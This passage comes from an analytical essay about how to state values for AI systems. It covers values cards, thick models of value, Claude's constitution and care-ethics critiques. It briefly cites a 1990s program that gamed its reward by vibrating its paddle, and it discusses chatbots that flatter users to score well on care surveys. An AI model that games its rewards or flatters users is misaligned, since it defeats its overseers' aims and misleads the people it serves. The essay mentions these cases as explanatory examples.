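These ratings show that people accepted their cards, but they don't establish that the cards are accurate. People in the choice blindness experiments accepted and defended answers they had never given. In the card study, a participant whose value resembled an existing card saw that card instead of one written for her. When the researchers checked later, 95 per cent said the shared card represented them well. Many of them were probably right, since the program had looked for a close match, but some may have agreed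 because the card was well written and sounded like something they would believe.

The stories raise a similar problem, because the researchers told GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that the model's biases could sway participants, and they suggest using real people's stories in future.

The researchers also claim that the cards apply beyond the questions that prompted them. When participants saw cards from all three scenarios, they chose 38.2 per cent of those written for their own scenario and 38.3 per cent of those written for the others. The cards may apply widely, but very general cards would produce the same result. "Religious Adherence", for example, would fit any question a religious person might ask.

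Nobody had trained a model on the moral graph when the paper was published, so the study tests how people responded to the descriptions but not how well the descriptions guide a model.

### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment*, by Edelman and colleagues, including all three moral graph researchers, extends this work to companies and governments as well as AI systems. A woman may join a social network because she wants meaningful connection. The recommendation program measures this as time spent on the site, the company counts her among its daily users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Each successive measure omits more of what she wanted, and a system that does well on all three may keep her scrolling alone.

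They propose "thick models of value", which would restrict what counts as a value without deciding which values people should hold. A model could do this by specifying the form a value must take, as the cards do. It could also require a link to real practice, so that a rule counts as a norm only if some community accepts it. Or it could check whether a value holds up across many people and situations, or whether it improves on the value it replaces. For example, respect for the person one is talking to might replace both honesty and tact if it explains when each should come first.

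An assistant with a thick model of values might ask a user who wants to be healthy whether she cares about enjoying physical activity or about living as long as possible. An assistant with a model of preferences might simply optimise whatever she had measured so far. But an ordinary chatbot could ask her the same question, so the example doesn't show that a thick model is necessary. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

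Deciding what form a value may take is also less neutral than Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman suggest. They classified "you would be committing murder" as an ideological statement and looked for a more personal value behind it. The value that won in that part of the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", emphasises the girl's own conscience and her relationship with her faith. But the participant had said that abortion was wrong whatever the girl's conscience told her. The participant might reasonably feel that the format had excluded her main claim before anyone had argued against it. Rousse has a more basic objection, that any list of values abstracts from caring.

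### Whether the model can fill in the rest

All this structure would be unnecessary if a language model could already interpret "kind" and "wise" as people mean them. The host's old friend needed little more than "Be tactful". A language model trained on many accounts of dinners, apologies and hurt feelings may likewise need only a page of ordinary words.

Anthropic relies on something like this argument. In *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, thezvi quotes the company's explanation that it uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" about Claude because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts, given all the human text in its training. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman concede that relying on what a model has already learned "could work", but they object that people could not find out what values the model was applying, and that those values might be merely average or biased by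 the training text.

Spangher and colleagues' study also provides evidence that written criteria are not yet enough. An articulability gap remained even when a language model with this background applied them, though a stronger model might narrow it.

*Co-Constructing Alignment* describes a case that shows how a model can interpret a stated value literally and overlook its purpose. Twelve researchers kept diaries of times when a language model's answer did not fit the situation. One of them was planning a study using a "lived experience" approach, in which people who have been through something help shape research on it, and asked what to do if participants became distressed. The model suggested that leaving out people in the middle of a mental health crisis would be inconsistent with the approach, because it would avoid certain experiences. That follows from the literal meaning of the term,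 since a crisis is a lived experience. But people use the approach out of respect for participants, and recruiting someone in the middle of a crisis could harm them.

In another example, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman had Claude 2.1, a model from 2023, pick the most relevant principle from its constitution at each turn of a conversation. A parent wrote that her son hated how Ritalin made him feel and was bored at school. Claude followed a principle against giving medical advice, and suggested talking to the doctor and asking the teachers how to keep him engaged in class. She replied that she was overwhelmed, that the teachers got angry when he didn't take it, and that she saw no other way. Claude then chose a principle about encouraging "life, liberty, and personal security". It said it was sorry she felt overwhelmed, and told her to get a second opinion and "Stay hopeful!" Both replies followed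 the principles and acknowledged her worries, but neither included a question, and most of the advice would have suited almost any parent in her position. The researchers contrasted this with a conversation one of them had with GPT-4 using the values cards. Since they changed both the model and the principles, the comparison doesn't show which change made the difference.

Better models will probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. A good teacher who reads "be helpful" knows it doesn't mean handing out exam answers, and a capable model can learn this from what teachers have written. Knowing common practice helps less when a group's practice differs from the majority's. Edelman and colleagues imagine an AI moderator that bans members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed among themselves. The moderator applies the rule against slurs as most people would, but the rule was meant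 to protect the people being banned.

Training on what people write is also less useful where common practice is wrong. A model trained only on what people wrote in Huck Finn's home town would have learned exactly how they used the word "honest", and might well have answered that an honest boy would send Jim back.

### Why state values publicly

An incomplete statement of values still gives people something to object to. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany calls Anthropic's constitution a meaningful contribution to transparency and accountability, though he thinks it could have been more transparent. He points out that it includes matters that may embarrass the company, such as the general priority of Anthropic's interests over those of its users. A user who disagrees with this priority can quote the passage and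 demand a change. If a reward model had learned the same priority from thousands of comparisons, the user would first have to prove that it existed.

A written text also lets people distinguish a flaw in the stated values from a failure in training. If Claude flatters a user, either the constitution permits flattery and Anthropic should revise it, or the constitution forbids it and the training failed. Tests such as OpenAI's help distinguish these cases, though it would be better if outsiders ran them too. Without tests, a buyer may mistake a company's published intentions for evidence of how its product behaves.

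Stated values are easier to inspect than to agree on, because the statements that most people accept are often the vaguest. One of the public deliberations that Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman criticise produced the principle that "The AI should be fun". Nearly everyone can support that, partly because it doesn't commit them to anything. A more specific statement guides a model better but gives people more to disagree about.

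Attaching cases to a principle can make agreement on it more meaningful. A hundred people might all vote for "Be kind to a grieving guest" and then disagree about whether the host should have kept talking about hospitals. Their disagreement would show them what the principle had left open. They might then agree that the host should follow the guest's lead, or find that they want different things and ask for a system that treats them differently. If they had only voted on the principle, they would not have seen this disagreement, and a reward model trained on their choices would have resolved it without their knowledge.

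Public statements of values also show who chose them. Askell and Carlsmith wrote much of *Claude's constitution*, with contributions from many other people and several Claude models. Readers can ask why a small group at one company should decide how a system used by millions of people behaves. Publishing the constitution doesn't answer that question, but it at least lets people outside the company propose different wording. Anthropic has released the text for anyone to use or adapt without permission.

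## Proposals to start from care instead of values

The philosopher B. Scot Rousse thinks that developers go wrong as soon as they treat a list of values as the thing to align with, so better wording in a constitution would not satisfy him. He has worked on this argument with the mathematician David Spivak, and so far it exists mainly in short pieces. Rousse (2025) set out the fullest version in slides for a seminar in Oxford. On his blog, *Without Why*, he calls his joint notes with Spivak "a promissory fragment".

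### Values as abstractions from caring

The argument has four steps:

1. People care before they say what they value. Certain people and projects draw their attention, and they look after them.
2. To make plans or compare options, people need something they can write down, so they extract a value from their caring. A value can go on a list or into a spreadsheet.
3. They forget where the value came from and treat it as a fixed fact about themselves or their organisation.
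4. They then serve the value for its own sake, and can lose touch with what they cared about.

The first step draws partly on Spivak's claim in *Plausible Fiction* (2024) that "care tends to actualize potential". A music teacher who cares about a pupil listens for what the pupil might be able to play next year. A list of values describes what a person already holds, so it has no obvious place for such potential.

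Rousse gives two examples of the later steps. The preference boxes on a dating site sort people into types and turn what they care about into data for an algorithm. At Amazon, he says, customer satisfaction became a rigid value that led to dangerous or humiliating conditions for workers.

Rousse traces the modern idea of "values" to the nineteenth century and thinks it has two sides. His example of the first is the German sociologist Max Weber, who held that scholars choose their questions because of values but should keep value judgements out of their findings. A sociologist who follows Weber can report, as a fact about Calvinist merchants, that they valued hard work, without saying whether they were right to. For the second, Rousse quotes the American historian Gertrude Himmelfarb, who complained that the word brings with it the assumption that all moral ideas are subjective and relative.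 He adds that people today "have" values, rank them, wear them on a shirt and delete them when they like.

The two sides seem to conflict, because nobody can delete a fixed fact. Rousse answers that both belong to an observer who looks at a life from outside. A woman filling in a dating profile describes herself much as a stranger might. She can change the description tomorrow, but that won't stop her caring about her brother.

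This history is weak evidence against values, because the origin of a word does not settle what people mean by it now. Himmelfarb is also an awkward source to cite against values, because she objected to relativism rather than abstraction. She wanted to return to Victorian virtues such as thrift and self-reliance, which are as general as any value and as easy to list.

### Whether abstraction is to blame

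Rousse objects to how people use values when he advises them to ask "Who cares about these values?" and to remember that values are provisional. He also makes a stronger claim, that values are an "ontological self-misunderstanding", meaning that people who think in terms of values misunderstand what kind of beings they are. This stronger claim rests on Heidegger's account of care, and the examples do not establish it.

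Suppose the woman on the dating site ticks "university graduate" because she likes to talk about books. The site then hides an electrician who reads widely but has no degree. She may remember why she ticked the box, but she cannot make an exception for him because the program applied her list before she saw anyone. The list would have done little harm if she had gone through the profiles herself. The problem comes from giving it to something that cannot check it against her reason for writing it.

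The Amazon example has a different weakness. A manager could remember exactly why customers matter, and picture an old man waiting for his parcel, but still drive the warehouse staff too hard because he doesn't care about them. A second stated value, such as safe work, might remind him of the staff, so the example could equally support a longer list of values.

The second step shows only that a value leaves out some of the caring it came from, as every description leaves out some of what it describes. *Who cares about a computation?* (Spivak, 2026) recounts how Alan Turing based his account of calculating on the people, often women, who did it for a living. He kept four of their abilities: reading a page, erasing and replacing what was on it, turning to another page, and keeping track of where they were. He left out why anyone wanted the answer. His account was still good enough to found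 computer science, and it would mislead only someone who took it for a full description of those people.

Rousse (2025) also argues, in *Care at the Edge of Automation*, that nobody can properly tend to what matters while trying to optimise and control it. His examples are factory farming and friendships run as a series of transactions. The claim is false when put this strongly. The father of a diabetic child measures her blood sugar several times a day and tries to control it closely because he cares about her. Rousse also gives a weaker version, that people fail if they "try only to optimize or control". That seems right, since the father also has to notice when his daughter is tired of being tested.

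### Abstraction that brings people closer

Care ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that grew out of the work of Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings, and its followers have long distrusted abstraction. In *The Abstract Other*, published in the philosophy journal *Hypatia*, Norgren Hansson (2025) defends abstraction from within care ethics. She distinguishes two kinds of abstraction that critics conflate. Conceptual abstraction is the loss of detail in moving from "this retriever" to "dog" to "mammal". Contextual abstraction is the effect of that move on the relationship between people, which may be to bring them closer or push them apart.

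In one of Norgren Hansson's examples, a small child called Gilly lies and hits, and her parent is ashamed and starts to pull away. A friend says that three-year-olds are like that. For a moment the parent sees Gilly as one three-year-old among many, which makes it easier to go back to her. In another example, employers keep rejecting Ama because of how her name sounds, and Taylor is not allowed to adopt a child because of her sexual orientation. When Ama calls her own experience "discrimination", Taylor understands her better, even though the word leaves out nearly every detail. Norgren Hansson adds that Ama may sometimes need a listener who attends to her own circumstances rather than to what she shares with Taylor.

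A parent who thinks "all children whine" is also abstracting, but uses the thought as an excuse to ignore the child. The two remarks are almost the same, but what the parent does next is different. Norgren Hansson's test, which she takes from Noddings, is whether the recipient experiences the result as care. The test is sensible but can fail, since people may hide what they feel, as Ruth did.

She also accepts the philosopher Ornaith O'Dowd's point that a situation may contain endless facts and a carer has to leave most of them out. This counts against the stronger version of Rousse's claim. The host was selective too when he responded to one guest's silence and ignored everything else at the table. If caring is already selective, selectiveness can't be what is wrong with stated values.

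Norgren Hansson's argument gives less support to a company's list of values. Most of her examples involve people who know each other and can correct a clumsy word on the spot. She also thinks that principles of care describe what people have already found in their relationships, and do not move anyone to act. This defends stated values as descriptions and as a way to share an experience, but a developer needs them to guide a system that was never part of those relationships.

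### Four skills of caring

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses the word "enfeeblement" for the gradual loss of the knowledge people need to run their own lives as machines take over their work. In *Two AI Conferences and Eight Punk Shows* (2026), Rousse writes that he fears a deeper loss, of the capacity to care. He treats caring as four connected skills, which he describes in that post and in *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* (2026):

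- Receptivity is noticing what calls for one's involvement.
- Articulation is putting a concern into words.
- Commitment under uncertainty is taking a stand on something without a guarantee that it will work out.
- Coordination is looking after it with other people, through requests, offers, promises and repair when something goes wrong.

Suppose a woman who walks past a school every morning notices that the children hesitate at the kerb. She tells a neighbour that something is wrong with the crossing, and after several conversations they agree that drivers can't see the children behind the parked cars. She decides to campaign for a parking ban, though the council may refuse. She asks people to come to a meeting, promises to book the hall, forgets, and apologises.

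Articulation is one of the four skills, so Rousse accepts stating what matters, but he objects to statements that have lost their connection with the caring behind them. He worries that people who let AI write their messages and arguments will skip the struggle to find words, which is how a concern becomes a commitment. If the woman had typed her first uneasy remark into a chatbot and received a finished petition against speeding, she would have finished a week sooner, but her campaign would have been about the wrong thing.

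But a good assistant might have asked her what exactly she saw, and she would have reached the parked cars sooner. People also borrow words from each other. In Rousse's example, most of the women who found the phrase "sexual harassment" useful had not coined it. The important thing seems to be whether a person checks the words against what she noticed, wherever they came from.

This may be harder to keep up than it sounds. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes how a narrow skill can decline because people always hand it over first, and offers no sure remedy. It is usually sensible each time to hand over the task that frees the most attention. If that task is finding words, people could lose practice in it without deciding to.

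Rousse wants developers to change their aim, a shift he sums up as "from catering to caring". He argues that caring generates values, so an AI system that satisfied everyone's present preferences while their ability to form new concerns wasted away would be aligned only with the values their past caring had produced. He asks whether a system widens or narrows what people notice, and whether it clarifies their commitments or replaces them with recommendations.

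None of this requires the system itself to care about anything. Rousse calls current AI an "indifferent intelligence", but he has left open whether anyone should try to make it care. His friend Blake Elias warned him that a machine able to care might not care about people.

### How current training methods resemble care

Some elements of these proposals may already be present in ordinary AI research. In *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, Christian (2025) sorts training methods by the relationship each sets up between a person and a machine.

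When developers write the scoring rule by hand, the person is like a manager and the machine like a subordinate working for a bonus. In the 1990s two researchers gave a football-playing program a small reward for taking possession of the ball, and it learned to vibrate its paddle so that it did so many times a second. Christian compares this to an economist who paid his daughter a dollar whenever she helped her little brother use the toilet, and found her forcing the boy to drink water. But in a family the carer sets the rewards as a short-term tactic, whereas here the machine is supposed to be the carer and is also the one working for rewards.

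In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches a person, infers the goal behind their behaviour and adopts it. This is closer to caring, because the helper takes on the other person's aims. Eighteen-month-old children do something similar when they open a door for an adult whose hands are full. But the method alone covers only what a person can demonstrate, which is a problem for someone too frail to show how he would like to be helped out of a chair. Carers also give help that nobody has asked for.

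People can teach a system by comparing examples of its behavior, without demonstrating the behavior themselves. In 2017, researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by choosing the better of two clips a few hundred times, which took about an hour. They could not have specified the movement in numbers or performed it with a joystick, but they could recognize it. With language models, the people choosing usually don't know the eventual user, so Christian likens the result to the approval of a focus group.

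Christian thinks real care requires more than any of these methods provides. In his view, a carer accepts people as they are and helps them look after each other and, where possible, stop needing care. His example of care that fails to do either is E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which a machine provides everyone with food and medical treatment, and babies who seem likely to grow too strong for that life are killed at birth.

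A carer must also sometimes refuse to help. A machine that inferred a compulsive gambler's goals from his behaviour would help him place his bets. Christian offers several possible grounds for refusing: the carer's own wishes, what the gambler will later be glad of, his higher purposes, or a more objective idea of what is good for him. The last two clearly require a view about what is worth wanting, which the gambler may dispute. So a system that began with care would still need values to justify a refusal, and the gambler could reasonably ask it to state them.

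### Civic AI

The American political theorist Joan Tronto treats care as a process with several phases. Someone notices a need, takes responsibility for it and does the work, and the person who receives the care responds. If the response shows that the carer misunderstood the need, the process starts again. Her account still includes values. Norgren Hansson quotes her as saying that the ethic of care "entails a basic value", namely that proper care for others is good.

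Caroline Green, of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, and Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, have based a proposal for AI on Tronto's work. They announced a book and website about it in a podcast from the Institute for Ethics in AI (2025). *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care*, from the same institute, lists their six principles: attentiveness, responsibility, competence, responsiveness, solidarity and symbiosis. They use "symbiosis" to mean that an AI system should be a shared good that belongs to a community and does not keep growing. They compare such a system to a *kami*, a Shinto spirit that watches over one place.

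Suppose a town uses AI to schedule visits by home carers. Under these principles, the town would first find out what matters to the people it visits, such as having the same carer each morning. Somebody would be responsible for mistakes, and the schedule would have to work. If clients and carers then said that twenty minutes was too short for a bath, the town would change the system. It would also try to settle conflicts between clients openly, and it would not let use of the software spread to tasks nobody had asked for.

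All six principles are stated values, and rather general ones. Green and Tang improve on a plain list with the fourth, which lets the people affected keep correcting what the others mean in practice. In the dating example, the woman could tell the site about the electrician. But correction favours people who speak up. A client with dementia may not be able to say that the visits frighten her, and a majority of clients might ask for carers of their own race. The town would need a rule against granting that request, regardless of how many people made it.

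Green and Tang say their approach complements existing alignment work, including its technical safeguards. They call it an invitation, not a finished framework.

### Partiality, auditing and the language of care

Care favours whoever is close at hand, as in Noddings's account. Rousse accepts that what people care about depends on their own history and can drive them to act against reason and morality. An AI system could have the same fault. For example, a father in a custody dispute might describe his former wife to a chatbot every night. The more receptive the chatbot is to him, the more its advice may wrong the mother, who is not there to give her side. A stated rule of fairness to people outside the conversation would give her some protection.

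Care is also hard to audit. An inspector can easily check whether a chatbot ever states the dose of a drug, but it is harder to check whether the chatbot is attentive. If she counted how often it asks follow-up questions, the company would soon train it to ask more. Attentiveness would then be one of the spreadsheet entries that Rousse warns about. If she asked users whether they felt cared for, a chatbot that flattered them would score well. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) adds that an AI system has no welfare of its own to look after, so users get attention without having to give any. They may come to expect the same from their friends and withdraw when friends disappoint them, and a survey could miss this because their satisfaction with the chatbot might rise at the same time.

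Care is also easy to claim, partly because people are quick to see it. According to Revaluing Care's *Care Norms and Carebots*, many elderly users of care robots try to help a robot that seems lost, or suggest that it prefers one person to another.

In *AI companies are adopting ‘care language’* (July 2026), Green, Macaskill and Steffeney warned that technology companies were taking over the vocabulary of caregiving. They cited Anthropic's constitution, which mentions genuine care, and an OpenAI policy paper that recommends care work to people who lose their jobs to AI. They worried first about "care-washing", in which companies use caring words to disguise products that serve the company by keeping users engaged and collecting their data. They also feared that people would gradually expect less of care once they accepted that software could provide it. Finally, they warned that companies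 might borrow the moral standing of caregivers, most of whom are women and many of whom are badly supported, while governments treat AI as a reason to spend less on caregivers.

The warning gives reasons for suspicion, but it doesn't show that either company's words are false. Its writers also have a stake. Macaskill heads Scottish Care, Steffeney runs an organisation for care technology, and Green helped to create Civic AI, which uses the same vocabulary. Green could answer that she wants outsiders to be able to hold companies to that vocabulary. She and her co-writers call for minimum standards, independent oversight and a formal role for caregivers in setting both. In a shorter article, *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?*, Green objects that companies are already defining care without the people who give and receive it.

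Green and colleagues observe in their warning that the caring thing is often to discourage someone from using a system so much, which suggests a usable test of care. A company that sells by the hour or the subscription loses money when its product discourages use, so evidence that the product does this would be more convincing than a paragraph about wellbeing.

### What people have tried so far

The training methods that Christian describes have the longest record, but researchers tested them on helicopter stunts, backflips and written answers, not on whether anyone was better cared for. Green and Tang cite vTaiwan, an online platform that Taiwan has used to involve the public in decisions, including rules for Uber. It is a precedent for public participation, but it doesn't show that an AI system designed around their six principles treats people better, and they describe no trial of such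 a system in their account.

Norgren Hansson's article is conceptual, and Rousse's main statement of the four skills is a six-page position paper without an experiment. In June 2026 Rousse mentioned that a researcher at Cornell University had proposed training a language model on a constitution drawn from the four skills. The project would turn his account of care into a written list of principles, a format he distrusts. It would also let researchers compare the model with others trained on different constitutions, and his argument needs that evidence.

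Rousse's claim that AI wears the skills away could be tested without training a model. Researchers could randomly assign people who have to write to a bereaved friend to write either alone or from a chatbot's draft, and find out three months later who had visited the friend. Rousse would presumably expect more visits from the people who had to find their own words. He might be wrong, because the students in the poster experiment also found their own words and ended up less happy with what they chose.
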